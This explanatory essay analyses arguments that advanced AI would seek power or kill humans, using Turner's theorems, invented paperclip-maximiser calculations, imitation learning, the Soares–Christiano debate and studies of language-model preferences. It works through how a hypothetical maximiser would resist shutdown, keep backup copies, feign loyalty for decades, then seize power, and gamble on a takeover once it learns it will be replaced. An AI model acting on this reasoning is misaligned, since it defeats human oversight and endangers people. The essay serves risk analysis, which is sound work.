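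The proof covers only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower other agents, so the theorems do not show that such agents would tend to kill humans.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removed the requirement that the agent act optimally. In its simplified Pac-Man game, going left means death by ghost, while going right leads to a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. An agent that picks the outcome with the highest value chooses death in two of them and survival in four.

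The same reasoning applies to any decision-maker that is retargetable, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. If every setting that leads to death has n distinct counterparts that lead to survival, the settings that lead to survival outnumber those that lead to death by at least n to 1. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2. An agent that chose death whatever its settings would not be retargetable, so the theorem would not apply to it.

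Retargeting also requires an algorithm capable of reaching different targets. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which a player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never managed to leave the first room, so no change to its rewards could have sent it anywhere else. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, could find its way around, so its rewards could influence where it went. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so will eventually produce agents that tend to seek power in the real world.

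These theorems count every shuffle equally, which is a weakness when applying them to real AI. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions are more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to choose good ones. If designers reliably chose goals that favoured accepting shutdown, it wouldn't matter that most shuffles of those goals favoured resisting it. Turner and Tadepalli note that their results are not a concern if the AI's goals match human interests.

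A paperclip maximiser's goal is known and shutdown means fewer paperclips, so we can conclude that it would avoid shutdown without any counting. The theorems are more useful for judging whether paperclips are a special case. They suggest that, at least in simple worlds, a far-sighted agent with a different goal would often avoid shutdown too.

### What humans are worth to the maximiser

Whether human extinction is a loss to the maximiser depends on what humans do for paperclip production. Their net value to it is

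N = a − r − pV

where a is the output humans add, r is the output the AI could get from the resources they use, and pV is the output it expects to lose to their interference. V is the AI's future output, and p is the chance that humans permanently stop it. If N is positive, human extinction is a loss to the AI, and if N is negative, it is a gain.

At first, the AI that expects to make 10^30 paperclips relies on people to run power stations, mine metal and repair machines. If all humans died then, it would stop working and lose its whole future output. Later it becomes self-sufficient, and human labour adds only 10^12 paperclips. In both periods, humans use resources that could become 10^20 paperclips, and their 1-in-10,000 chance of stopping the AI reduces its expected output by 10^26. On these invented numbers, the AI does better with humans alive until it is self-sufficient, and better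 without them afterwards.

| Paperclips | Before the AI is self-sufficient | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output humans add | 10^30 | 10^12 |
| Output their resources would yield | 10^20 | 10^20 |
| Expected loss to their interference | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Net value of humans to the AI | about 10^30 | about −10^26 |
| Loss if someone destroys the AI and it has no successor | 10^30 | 10^30 |

In the first period, human extinction would be an existential catastrophe for the AI as well as for humans, so the AI would have a strong reason to help prevent a pandemic or nuclear war that could kill everyone. It would not have the same reason to protect each person, because it might need only a few hundred thousand engineers, miners and farmers. The table gives the net value of humanity as a whole, and most individuals might add nothing to it.

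In the second period, a paperclip maximiser gains from human extinction, almost entirely because it removes a threat. Removing the threat is worth a million times as much as the resources. Bostrom makes the same distinction in a footnote, writing that humans might be threats to such an AI but are certainly physical resources.

An AI is unlikely to become self-sufficient all at once. If it has a probability s of being able to carry on without humans, it loses an expected (1 − s) × 10^30 paperclips from their extinction and gains about 10^26. It gains overall only if s is above 99.99%. An AI that was 99% sure it could manage alone would still lose about 10^28 paperclips on average if humans died out. This gives people some protection while the AI is unsure, but it also gives the AI a reason to build robots and power stations to reduce its doubt.

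The calculation also assumes that humans disappear without a fight. If the AI had to attack them and would be destroyed if it failed, attacking would be worthwhile only if the chance of failure was below about 1 in 10,000. Above that, the expected loss would exceed the 10^26 paperclips the AI stood to gain.

A paperclip maximiser might prefer to take control without killing everyone. Confining people so securely that they could never stop it would remove the main threat, and killing them afterwards would gain it only about 10^20 more paperclips. It therefore has a much stronger reason to take power from humans than to kill them. But it would still want those extra paperclips, so confined humans would survive only as long as killing them would use more resources than it freed.

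### If someone destroys the maximiser

The AI's own destruction costs it 10^30 paperclips in both periods, unless a successor with the same goal carries on. If there is a probability q that such a successor takes over, and it would make V′ paperclips, the loss is

V − qV′

If a backup copy has a 99% chance of taking over and making the full 10^30 paperclips, the expected loss from destroying the original is only 10^28. A maximiser would therefore have reason to keep many copies in many places. If another machine could make 2 × 10^30 paperclips, but only by using the original's parts, the loss would be negative and the AI would accept its own destruction.

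If a paperclip maximiser is destroyed, a successor can replace it only if the successor also has the goal of making paperclips. A new AI that made staples or served its owners well would be worthless by the maximiser's measure. Unlike people who had lost a value learner, the maximiser's owners would probably not want to build another, though they might restart an old copy if they blamed the fault on the power supply.

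### Why it would accept a long delay

In 2003, Bostrom estimated what humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. He counted about 10 trillion stars in the local supercluster and assumed that each could support 10 billion people. On those assumptions, humanity would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives for every second of delay. He called the unused energy of the stars an astronomical waste.

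Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than avoiding delay, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades. He calculated that lowering the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

The same argument applies to paperclips. Suppose the maximiser can produce them at a steady rate for T years. Delaying the start by d years loses a fraction d/T of the total, while reducing the risk of losing everything by Δ saves a fraction Δ. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

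d < Δ × T

If T is a billion years, the AI would wait up to 10 million years to remove a 1% risk, and up to 100,000 years to remove the 1-in-10,000 risk from humans. Under Arbital's definition, a paperclip's value is proportional to how long it lasts. A delay would lose about twice as large a share of the total value, because it removes the paperclips that would have lasted longest, so the AI would wait only about half as long.

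A person can reject Bostrom's conclusion about humanity more easily than a paperclip maximiser can reject the equivalent conclusion about paperclips. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a reason to hurry, because those people will die if the technology that could save them comes too late. A maximiser doesn't care which paperclips exist, so those it makes later can fully replace those it might have made now.

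Such an AI might therefore cooperate for a long time before it acts against humans. If seizing power now has a 99% chance of success, and waiting 50 years would raise this to 99.9%, waiting gains an expected 9 × 10^27 paperclips and loses only 5 × 10^22 to the delay. During those 50 years, people might be unable to distinguish it from an AI loyal to them.

But waiting can be dangerous for the AI too. If people have a 1% chance each year of replacing it, its chance of lasting 50 years is 0.99^50, or about 60%. It would then do better to act at once, despite the lower chance of success.

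### Whether trade would protect humans

Some writers think a powerful AI would rather trade with humans than kill them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss Mark Waser's argument that cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal. They also mention J. Storrs Hall, who expects AIs to behave ethically to benefit from comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain by specialising even if one is better at every task. An AI that could do accounts faster than any human might still leave them to humans and spend its time designing factories.

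Comparative advantage explains why trading is better than leaving each other alone, but it doesn't show that trading is better than taking what the other party has. A landlord may profit from a tenant's rent and still evict the tenant if a buyer offers far more for the empty site. In the worked example, human labour adds 10^12 paperclips, but the resources humans use would yield 10^20 if made into paperclips.

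Benson-Tilsen and Soares model this choice formally by dividing the universe into regions and giving the agent a utility function that adds up the value of each region's state. In their simplest example, each region is a string of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a digit to gain one unit of energy, which leaves that position permanently disordered, or spend one unit to flip a digit. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in every region except the one where humans live, to which it gives no weight. As long as the other regions contain enough 0s to flip, every optimal plan burns all the digits in the human region except perhaps one.

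If the agent does value 1s in the human region, it sets as many digits there to 1 as is worthwhile and burns nearly all the rest, regardless of the arrangement the humans preferred.

One view is that a paperclip maximiser trades with humans only while trade brings in more than force or other means would. On this view, trade may well be the easier option while the AI is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. The argument from trade is therefore reasonable for an early AI but weak for a self-sufficient one that people can't resist.

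The physicist Frank Tipler has suggested that resources are so abundant that powerful AIs would leave humans alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that more energy elsewhere would not protect humans, because the AI could collect that energy and Earth's too. Each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on an average square metre stores about ten times that. Humans would be safe only if the AI would lose more than it gained by taking this energy.

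The model has only one agent that plans, and that agent knows the consequences of everything it does. A real AI might face others that would punish it for killing people. In the worked case, the gain from human extinction is only a 10,000th of the AI's future, so the AI would be deterred by a chance slightly above 1 in 10,000 that a stronger party would destroy it in retaliation.

Bostrom suggests that the AI might suspect it is in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence. If it thought the simulation was a test of how it treated weaker beings, it might spare humans. But it might also imagine a test that rewarded the opposite. Bostrom says nobody yet fully understands how such considerations would affect the AI.

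### Whether discounting shrinks the future

The figure of 10^30 is based on weighting a paperclip made a billion years from now the same as one made today. An AI that discounted the future at 1% a year would give a paperclip made 1,000 years from now about 1/23,000 of the weight of one made today. Its goal would differ from that of Arbital's maximiser, which doesn't discount, but designers might well build an AI that does.

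Discounting would make the AI much less patient. A one-year delay would lose it 1% of the value of its future, so it would wait only about one year to remove a 1% risk of destruction, compared with 10 million years without discounting. If it were destroyed, it would still lose everything it could achieve, although the discounted value of that loss would be smaller.

Humans might be safer for a while if the AI discounts the future, because their labour produces results soon. Suppose discounting shrinks the value of the AI's future to 10^15, and humans add 10^12 of that. Their 1-in-10,000 chance of stopping the AI lowers its expected value by 10^11. If turning their cities into wire would take so long that their resources are worth only 10^11, the net value of humans is 8 × 10^11, and the AI keeps them. But if better machinery raised the value of their resources to 10^13, the net value of humans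 would fall to about −9 × 10^12.

Bostrom also points out that discounting need not stop an AI from expanding. The AI places little value today on the resources a probe will gather in the distant future, but it also places little value on the resources needed to launch that probe then. When the time comes to decide, the launch looks as worthwhile as earlier ones did.

Turner and colleagues prove their theorem about avoiding shutdown only for agents that care about average reward over an unlimited future, so its conclusion may not hold for impatient agents. An agent with a discount factor (γ) of 0 cares only about the next state, and would let people shut it down tomorrow for a slightly higher reward today. But an impatient AI can still be dangerous. It may try a reckless plan instead of waiting for a more reliable one, and could kill humans before it is able to survive without them.

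### Whether it would risk everything on a gamble

Although the maximiser has looked very cautious so far, its utility is linear in paperclips, so it will risk losing everything if that raises the expected number of paperclips. Suppose an experiment has a 1-in-1,000 chance of giving the maximiser access to enough matter for 10^34 paperclips, and will otherwise destroy it. Running the experiment yields 10^31 paperclips on average, ten times as many as the maximiser expects without it, so the maximiser runs it.

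Suppose someone repeatedly offers a paperclip maximiser a bet that doubles its future with a probability of 51% and ends it with a probability of 49%. Each bet raises the expected number of paperclips by 2%, so the AI accepts every time. After ten bets, the expected number is about 22% higher, but the chance that the AI still exists is roughly 0.1%. If the offers continue, a perfectly consistent paperclip maximiser will almost certainly end up with nothing.

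So self-preservation is a weaker tendency than it first appears, and it depends on which gambles are available. If the reachable universe contains only enough matter for slightly more than 10^30 paperclips, and the AI already expects to make 10^30, no gamble can double that number, so the AI has a good reason to protect what it has. An AI that is unsure about physics might give some weight to the possibility of making far more, and nobody can say in advance how it would treat a very small chance of doing so.

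The AI has more to gain from a gamble when its prospects are poor. Suppose its operators plan to replace it, which leaves it a 1% chance of surviving to make its 10^30 paperclips. If it does nothing, it can expect 10^28 paperclips on average. If it tries to seize power with a 5% chance of success, it can expect 5 × 10^28, so the AI makes the attempt even though it will probably fail. Letting a maximiser find out that it will be replaced would therefore make it more dangerous until then.

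## AIs with limited, imitated or mixed goals

A paperclip maximiser always has a use for more resources, including the ones that keep people alive, because no number of paperclips is enough for it. The obvious remedy is to ask the AI for a fixed number of paperclips.

### Exactly one million paperclips

*Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (Salib and Goldstein, 2025) retells a version of Bostrom's story in which a powerful AI has the goal of making exactly one million paperclips. It makes them, but it can never be completely sure it has counted correctly, so it keeps recounting. Eventually it turns the whole solar system into equipment for counting paperclips more accurately.

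Suppose the AI's utility is 1 if there are exactly a million paperclips and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is then the probability that the number is right. If it is 99% sure after one count, and each further count cuts the remaining doubt to a tenth, a second count raises its expected utility by 0.009, a third by 0.0009 and a fourth by 0.00009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, and the AI has nothing else to spend its resources on, so capping its utility at 1 doesn't limit what it will do to get closer to 1.

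This AI could also have a reason to kill people. If there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that someone will one day take a paperclip from the pile, a self-sufficient AI could raise its expected utility by up to 0.0001 by killing everyone, and nothing in its goal outweighs that gain.

A time limit can help if it is part of the goal. Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend the game gathering resources to invest in better play. Likewise, an AI that cares only about how many paperclips exist at noon on Friday has no use for equipment that would take a century to build. After noon, neither human extinction nor its own destruction would matter to it, because nothing could change how many paperclips there had been. But it might still harm people before noon if that were a quick way to protect the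 paperclips. Short time limits also don't suit many of the things people want from AI, which take years.

Designers could also penalise the AI for effort. If each count lowers its utility by 0.0001, the AI stops after the third, because a fourth would add only 0.00009 before the penalty. But effort is hard to measure. If the penalty covered only the AI's own electricity, the AI could avoid it by building a second machine to do the counting.

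Another option is to let the AI stop once it is sure enough of reaching its goal. An AI that needs to be only 99% sure can ignore a 1-in-10,000 risk from people, but one that needs to be 99.999% sure can't. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that an AI seeking long-term reward would need extensive control over anything that could damage it, including humans, to be nearly certain of getting the maximum.

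A satisficer is an agent that accepts any result above a set standard. It doesn't need to take control of the world, but it has no reason to avoid doing so, since killing everyone might also make it at least 99% sure of its count. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky adds that a satisficer could meet its standard by building a maximiser, which might even take the least effort. A safer design would combine the limits by having the AI choose the plan that takes the least effort, including the effort of any machine it builds, from those that make it 99% sure by Friday.

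### Imitating humans

Developers train an imitation learner to predict what a person would do in a given situation. It then does what it predicts, rather than choosing actions for their results. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) examines six arguments that an advanced imitation learner could cause human extinction, and rejects all of them.

Their own argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, so it probably wouldn't do this. The argument depends on the AI copying people who wouldn't kill everyone, not on the AI losing anything when humans die.

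Cohen and Hutter credit the researcher David Krueger with the objection that an imitator might infer the wrong goal from watching skilled people. "Achieve X" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", and learning systems tend to favour simple explanations. An AI that watched skilled factory managers might conclude that they were making as many paperclips as possible. It would then do the same, and the best way to do that might involve taking over the world.

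Cohen and Hutter reply that an AI clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human planning from perfect planning. Even people who spend hours on the wording of a paper don't first seize the world's resources to get it right. The AI also has to explain all its data, not just the data about factory managers. A theory that people act like humans in most situations but like perfect maximisers in a few is more complicated than the theory that they always act like humans.

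Cohen and Hutter are less confident in their reply to another objection, that training might produce a network containing a planner with its own goal. The planner would imitate people until training ends and then pursue that goal. They answer that during training the planner would do nothing useful except approve the imitation, which a fixed "yes" could do just as well, so training would tend to gradually remove the planner. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how developers build the network.

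Under a forum post about Cohen and Hutter's paper, a reader objected that some people would control humanity if they could, but no one has been able to. This weakens the claim that an imitator wouldn't take control more than it weakens the claim that an imitator wouldn't kill everyone. Most tyrants want subjects, so a faithful imitation of one would probably keep people alive. But it might set up a permanent dictatorship, which could also be an existential catastrophe.

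The same reader thought imitators would be safe mainly because they wouldn't be very powerful. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly finds no reason to expect pure imitation to produce abilities beyond those of the people imitated. Developers who want a more capable AI therefore have a reason to add other kinds of training, and once they do, the argument that imitators are safe no longer applies. Cohen and Hutter exclude reinforcement learners and other long-term planners, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as humanlike as possible.

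A common compromise is to train an imitator further by reinforcement learning, while penalising it for straying too far from what the original imitator would do. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Cohen and colleagues show that this is not a reliable safeguard for an advanced AI. In a situation unlike any in its data, a good imitator gives some probability to actions people would never take, because the data doesn't settle what they would do. It should be especially slow to rule out behaviour that is simple to describe, such as getting as much reward as possible.

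Suppose something unprecedented happens, and the imitator gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to people responding with a plan to seize control of the reward signal and then following it to the end. If the trained AI follows this plan with certainty, its penalty is

log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 bits

however long the plan lasts. If developers allow a total of 20 bits over the AI's lifetime, the plan is within the limit. Measured against real people, who would never follow the plan, the divergence would be infinite. More data helps only very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

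Cohen and colleagues propose starting from an imitator that asks a human for help when it is uncertain, which in theory would avoid the problem. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) gives mathematical limits on the errors of such an imitator, which is designed to keep unlikely events unlikely. Running it exactly would take too much computation, and Cohen and colleagues could not yet test an approximate version.

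### A slight concern for humans

An AI might have many final goals, including a weak preference for humans to survive. Whether that preference would protect them depends on how much the AI could gain from their deaths.

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no concern for humans would kill them. Even if it left Earth alone, Earth would freeze once the AI enclosed the Sun to collect its energy. Humans who had built one superintelligence might also build another, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier than guarding against whatever they built next. He compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. Horses still exist because some people like having them around.

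In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano replied that killing humans would gain an AI perhaps a billionth to a trillionth more resources. He guessed that keeping Earth habitable would delay its expansion by about a month. Even a tiny preference about whether humans lived or died would therefore outweigh the gain in resources. He thought AIs would probably have some such preference, because the process that forms their preferences is messy and they would have been created by humans and interacted with them. People already spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on protecting the environment and other causes that do little for them personally.

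Sunlight provides a more exact example. Earth blocks a disc of light with its own radius r, while the Sun's light spreads over a sphere whose radius is the distance d from the Sun to Earth. With r = 6,371 km and d = 149.6 million km, the fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth is

πr² / 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

Suppose human survival makes up a share w of what an AI values, and the rest is proportional to how much of the Sun's output it collects. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10^-10 of that output, so leaving Earth its light preserves w and loses (1 − w) × 4.5 × 10^-10. The AI should leave the light if w is above about 4.5 × 10^-10, or one part in 2.2 billion. It would therefore spare Earth if w were one part in a billion, but not if w were one part in ten billion.

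Yudkowsky uses the same fraction to argue that an AI with no concern for humans would not spare them. He compares Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77 of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that doesn't mean he will. Yudkowsky is answering a version of Tipler's argument that AIs will leave humans alone because resources are abundant.

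The calculation and the analogy are compatible, because Yudkowsky's argument applies when w is zero. He also gives a reason to doubt that w would be above zero by chance. If Arnault spent $77 at a time on random things, he would run out of money before buying three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that. Christiano answers this kind of argument by saying that humans are not a random item, since they would have made the AI and dealt with it throughout its development.

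The sunlight threshold is too low if people could threaten the AI. The 1-in-10,000 chance that humans permanently stop the paperclip maximiser would reduce its expected value about 200,000 times as much as leaving Earth its light would. Christiano thinks a powerful AI could easily reduce this risk. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion by using less than a trillionth of its resources on security. Soares thinks monitoring people who were trying to evade it would be much harder than killing them, but the AI would also have to weigh how much it valued their survival.

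An AI with a slight concern for humans might also satisfy it without preserving life on Earth as people know it. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The AI could keep people alive in sealed habitats and use nearly all the remaining sunlight for its other goals. Keeping only a few thousand people alive would take even less energy. If that satisfied 99% of the AI's concern, sparing everyone else would satisfy only the remaining 1%, so w would need to be 100 times higher for the AI to spare them.

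| Situation | Share of the AI's value that human survival needs for the AI to spare everyone on Earth |
|---|---|
| Only sunlight matters | 4.5 × 10^-10 |
| Humans also pose a one-in-a-billion risk | about 1.5 × 10^-9 |
| Only sunlight matters, but a small habitat satisfies 99% of the AI's concern | about 4.5 × 10^-8 |
| Humans also pose a 1-in-10,000 risk | about 10^-4 |

These shares would be lower if the AI could reach many other stars, because Earth's sunlight would then be a much smaller part of its resources. They could be higher early on, when the AI might lose more from a slight delay than from giving up the sunlight.

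In his main reply, Soares says he thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something similar to humans, but he expects it to build an improved version rather than keep the originals. People who wanted to preserve nature might similarly redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered. He doesn't count such replacements as human survival, and he thinks that making an AI care about actual people, even slightly, is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

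This reply is strong if the AI likes having human-like things around, since it can probably make things it prefers to humans. It is weaker if the AI cares a little about what existing people want, because almost none of them want to be killed and replaced. Soares and Christiano disagree mostly about how likely an AI is to care in this second way, and the sunlight calculation can't settle that.

Christiano doesn't think an AI's slight concern for humans would make them safe. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. Expanding a few days sooner hardly matters to AIs as a group, but it could decide which of them wins, so an AI that slightly preferred to keep people alive might still sacrifice them. A weaker AI might kill people because it had no other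 way to control them. An AI might also dislike humans, in which case its slight preference would be to harm them.

Another commenter on the same post first estimated a 50% chance that a takeover by an AI with the wrong goals would kill more than 99% of people, then lowered the estimate to about 20%. All these figures are personal guesses. Even a takeover that everyone survived could be an existential catastrophe.

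### Whether training produces single-minded maximisers

Paperclip maximisers and AIs with mixed goals both pursue their goals consistently, taking any opportunity that raises their expected utility. Grace doubts that useful AIs have to work this way. Perfect maximisation takes more computation than any real machine could perform, so real agents only approximate it. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without trying to gain control of its power supply. Grace imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of simple rules, such as "if you are in the hallway, move north". It could reliably tidy a house without looking for new ways to make houses tidy, and nothing in its rules would push it to become more single-minded.

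She also argues that customers may not want maximisers. Employers often prefer workers who follow rules to ones who promote the company's success in unexpected ways. If maximisers tend to cause harmful side effects whenever their goals are slightly wrong, developers will have a commercial reason to build less extreme systems, though these may not be as safe as society would want.

Some people expect an inconsistent AI to make itself more consistent, because inconsistent preferences lead to bad choices. Grace gives an example of how this could fail. An agent prefers apples to bananas, considers bananas and oranges equally good, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below them, so it decides they are equal. But it still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, which is a circle. She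 thinks such failed repairs are probably less common than successful ones, but they show that an agent correcting itself step by step might not become a maximiser.

Salib and Goldstein add that language models learned to reason largely by imitating human text. In 2025, they wrote that these models did not appear to be maximisers of any kind, and that it was hard to imagine one consuming the world to recount some paperclips. But they warned that newer models get a second phase of training that rewards correct answers, however the models reach them. This training resembles how developers trained AlphaZero, a system that mastered board games with strategies people found strange, and it could push AIs back towards maximising.

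Yudkowsky makes a stronger version of this argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Developers want AIs that can solve hard problems such as curing cancer, and training on harder problems teaches an AI to notice its errors, try other approaches and keep going. The chess program Stockfish has no emotions, but it defends every pawn because it searches for moves that lead to a win. A version that conceded a pawn when it was certain to win would be more complicated to build. If a company built an AI that escaped to the woods with a solar panel and left people alone, the company would consider it a failure and build another.

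Yudkowsky also argues that an AI doesn't need to have a single goal to be dangerous. Suppose training gives it a hundred different goals, 99 of which it can satisfy with modest resources. If the last one always benefits from a little more energy, the AI still has a reason to enclose the whole Sun. He thinks training is likely to produce at least one such goal, because a goal that covers everything the AI knows about is simpler than one with built-in limits on space, time and effort.

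This is the best answer to the claim that training won't produce maximisers, because it accepts that AIs will have messy goals. But messy goals also support Christiano's case, because an AI with a hundred goals is more likely to have some concern for humans than an AI with one, and it might then leave Earth its share of the Sun's light and take the rest. The argument also assumes that the AI acts consistently on its unlimited goal, whereas Grace's household robot could tend to tidy without taking every opportunity to do so. Grace points out that it is an empirical question how strongly training and self-correction push AIs towards maximising, and how much maximising it would take to cause a disaster.

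## What current AI systems show about their goals

Researchers have begun looking for signs of maximising in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. So far these models don't closely resemble either a value learner or a paperclip maximiser. They can describe human values in detail, but nobody built them to choose actions based on an estimate of those values, as Dewey's agent does. They also have preferences that nobody seems to have intended, but these concern many different things, and what a model pursues depends heavily on its prompt.

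### Knowing human values and acting on them

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing. Predicting what a grieving character will say, or how an angry guest will review a hotel, takes some grasp of what people want. Developers then train the model to give answers that people rate highly. They also train newer models to solve problems whose answers a computer can check. A model gets most of its information about human values from the first stage, and the later stages change how it uses that information.

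In 2019, prominent researchers were still debating whether AI could ever understand human values, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026). Leading systems at the time learned by trial and error. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go by playing millions of games against itself, and it was unclear how to teach such a system what people care about. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former AI safety researcher, told Transformer that models trained on human writing now understand human values "fairly innately".

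A language model could know exactly what people value and have little motivation to bring it about, just as a fraudster can understand what a lonely widower wants without caring whether he gets it. Dearnaley gives an example from his own life in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026). He has known since his teens that evolution shaped him to pass on his genes. He is happily married with a child, and he has seriously considered becoming a sperm donor, which would pass on more of them, but he has never got around to it. People evolved strong feelings about love and family but none about sperm donation.

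There is some evidence of a gap between AI models' stated values and their behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Huang and colleagues in which different models' stated values were almost identical, far more alike than people's, but the models often didn't act in line with them.

Language models' knowledge of human preferences is also less consistent than a value learner would need. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to judge how much a person would pay for things such as flights and hotels. If a model judges that someone would pay $300 for one flight and $220 for another, it should also judge that $80 would make them indifferent to swapping. The models' answers broke this kind of rule by large margins, and no single utility function could reproduce them. A value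 learner that consulted a language model would have to treat its answers as unreliable evidence, much as it would treat human behaviour.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the best-known attempt to measure models' own preferences, in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, in case the model favoured one position.

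They then gave each outcome a utility that varies from one choice to the next, with an average μ and a standard deviation σ. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls less than z standard deviations above its average. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0 and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the model should choose x about 92% of the time. If one set of numbers also predicts choices that the researchers left out when fitting it, the model is choosing roughly as if it had a utility function.

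Across the 23 models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, the larger ones behaved more like utility maximisers. They had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing by coin flip would produce a circle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. The larger models' utilities for gambles were also closer to the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, whereas a perfect maximiser would always name it.

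Mazeika and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o was willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more averse to gaining power by force, but they also disliked outcomes in which their values later changed. Bostrom's argument about goal protection would predict this dislike, although Mazeika and colleagues say it does not indicate that current models actively resist such changes.

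To calculate these exchange rates, they fitted the utility of N units of something with a curve of the form

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

On this logarithmic curve, going from 10 lives saved to 20 adds as much utility as going from one million to two million. A paperclip maximiser's utility is linear, so going from one million paperclips to two million would be worth 100,000 times as much to it as going from 10 to 20. An agent with logarithmic utility in paperclips would still want more of them, but it would refuse the repeated 51% bets that almost certainly ruin the maximiser.

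The exchange rates have attracted the most criticism. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the country comparison on GPT-4o, using two scales. On a four-point scale that forced a choice, the model again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair. In a separate survey about values, reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed models' replies by more than the typical difference between countries.

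The neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that the model might deny having such a preference if asked directly, just as a biased employer might. An indifferent model should also split its forced choices about evenly, and GPT-4o did not. But their question was about the state of the world each option implies. A model might infer something from lives being saved in one country, perhaps about its hospitals, and prefer that world without valuing the country's people more. The ten-to-one figure is therefore weak evidence of what GPT-4o would do if lives were at stake.

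The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* applies a similar method to newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. It ranks people, companies and countries by each model's answers to questions such as which of two people it would rather see gain influence. The scores exclude refusals, so they would not reflect a model's reluctance to choose, which might be the most informative part of its response.

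### Whether the preferences motivate anything

A paperclip maximiser offered a million paperclips for the best essay would write the best essay it could. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tried something similar with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first repeated the forced choices, using outcomes such as lives saved in various countries, and found preferences as coherent as before. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices.

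Zhou and Ackerman then asked each model to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. This outcome came from either the top or bottom third of the model's own ranking. Other AI models judged pairs of entries without knowing which prize the prompt had offered. The researchers also tested other changes to the prompt, to check that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges would notice.

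| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked prize, against a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Appeal for a strong effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause as the prize, against no prize | 40.5% |

The models worked no harder for prizes they had ranked highly. They may not have believed in the sponsor, but they probably didn't simply ignore the prize, because the last row shows that they did worse work when winning would have funded something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. Training can apparently produce an aversion that affects a model's work, but a model's ranking of nationalities may just be a consistent way of answering an odd question.

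Preferences may matter more in other settings. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier research in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), models chose between actions with uncertain outcomes. Preferences inferred from those choices described the models' actions substantially better than the preferences the models stated.

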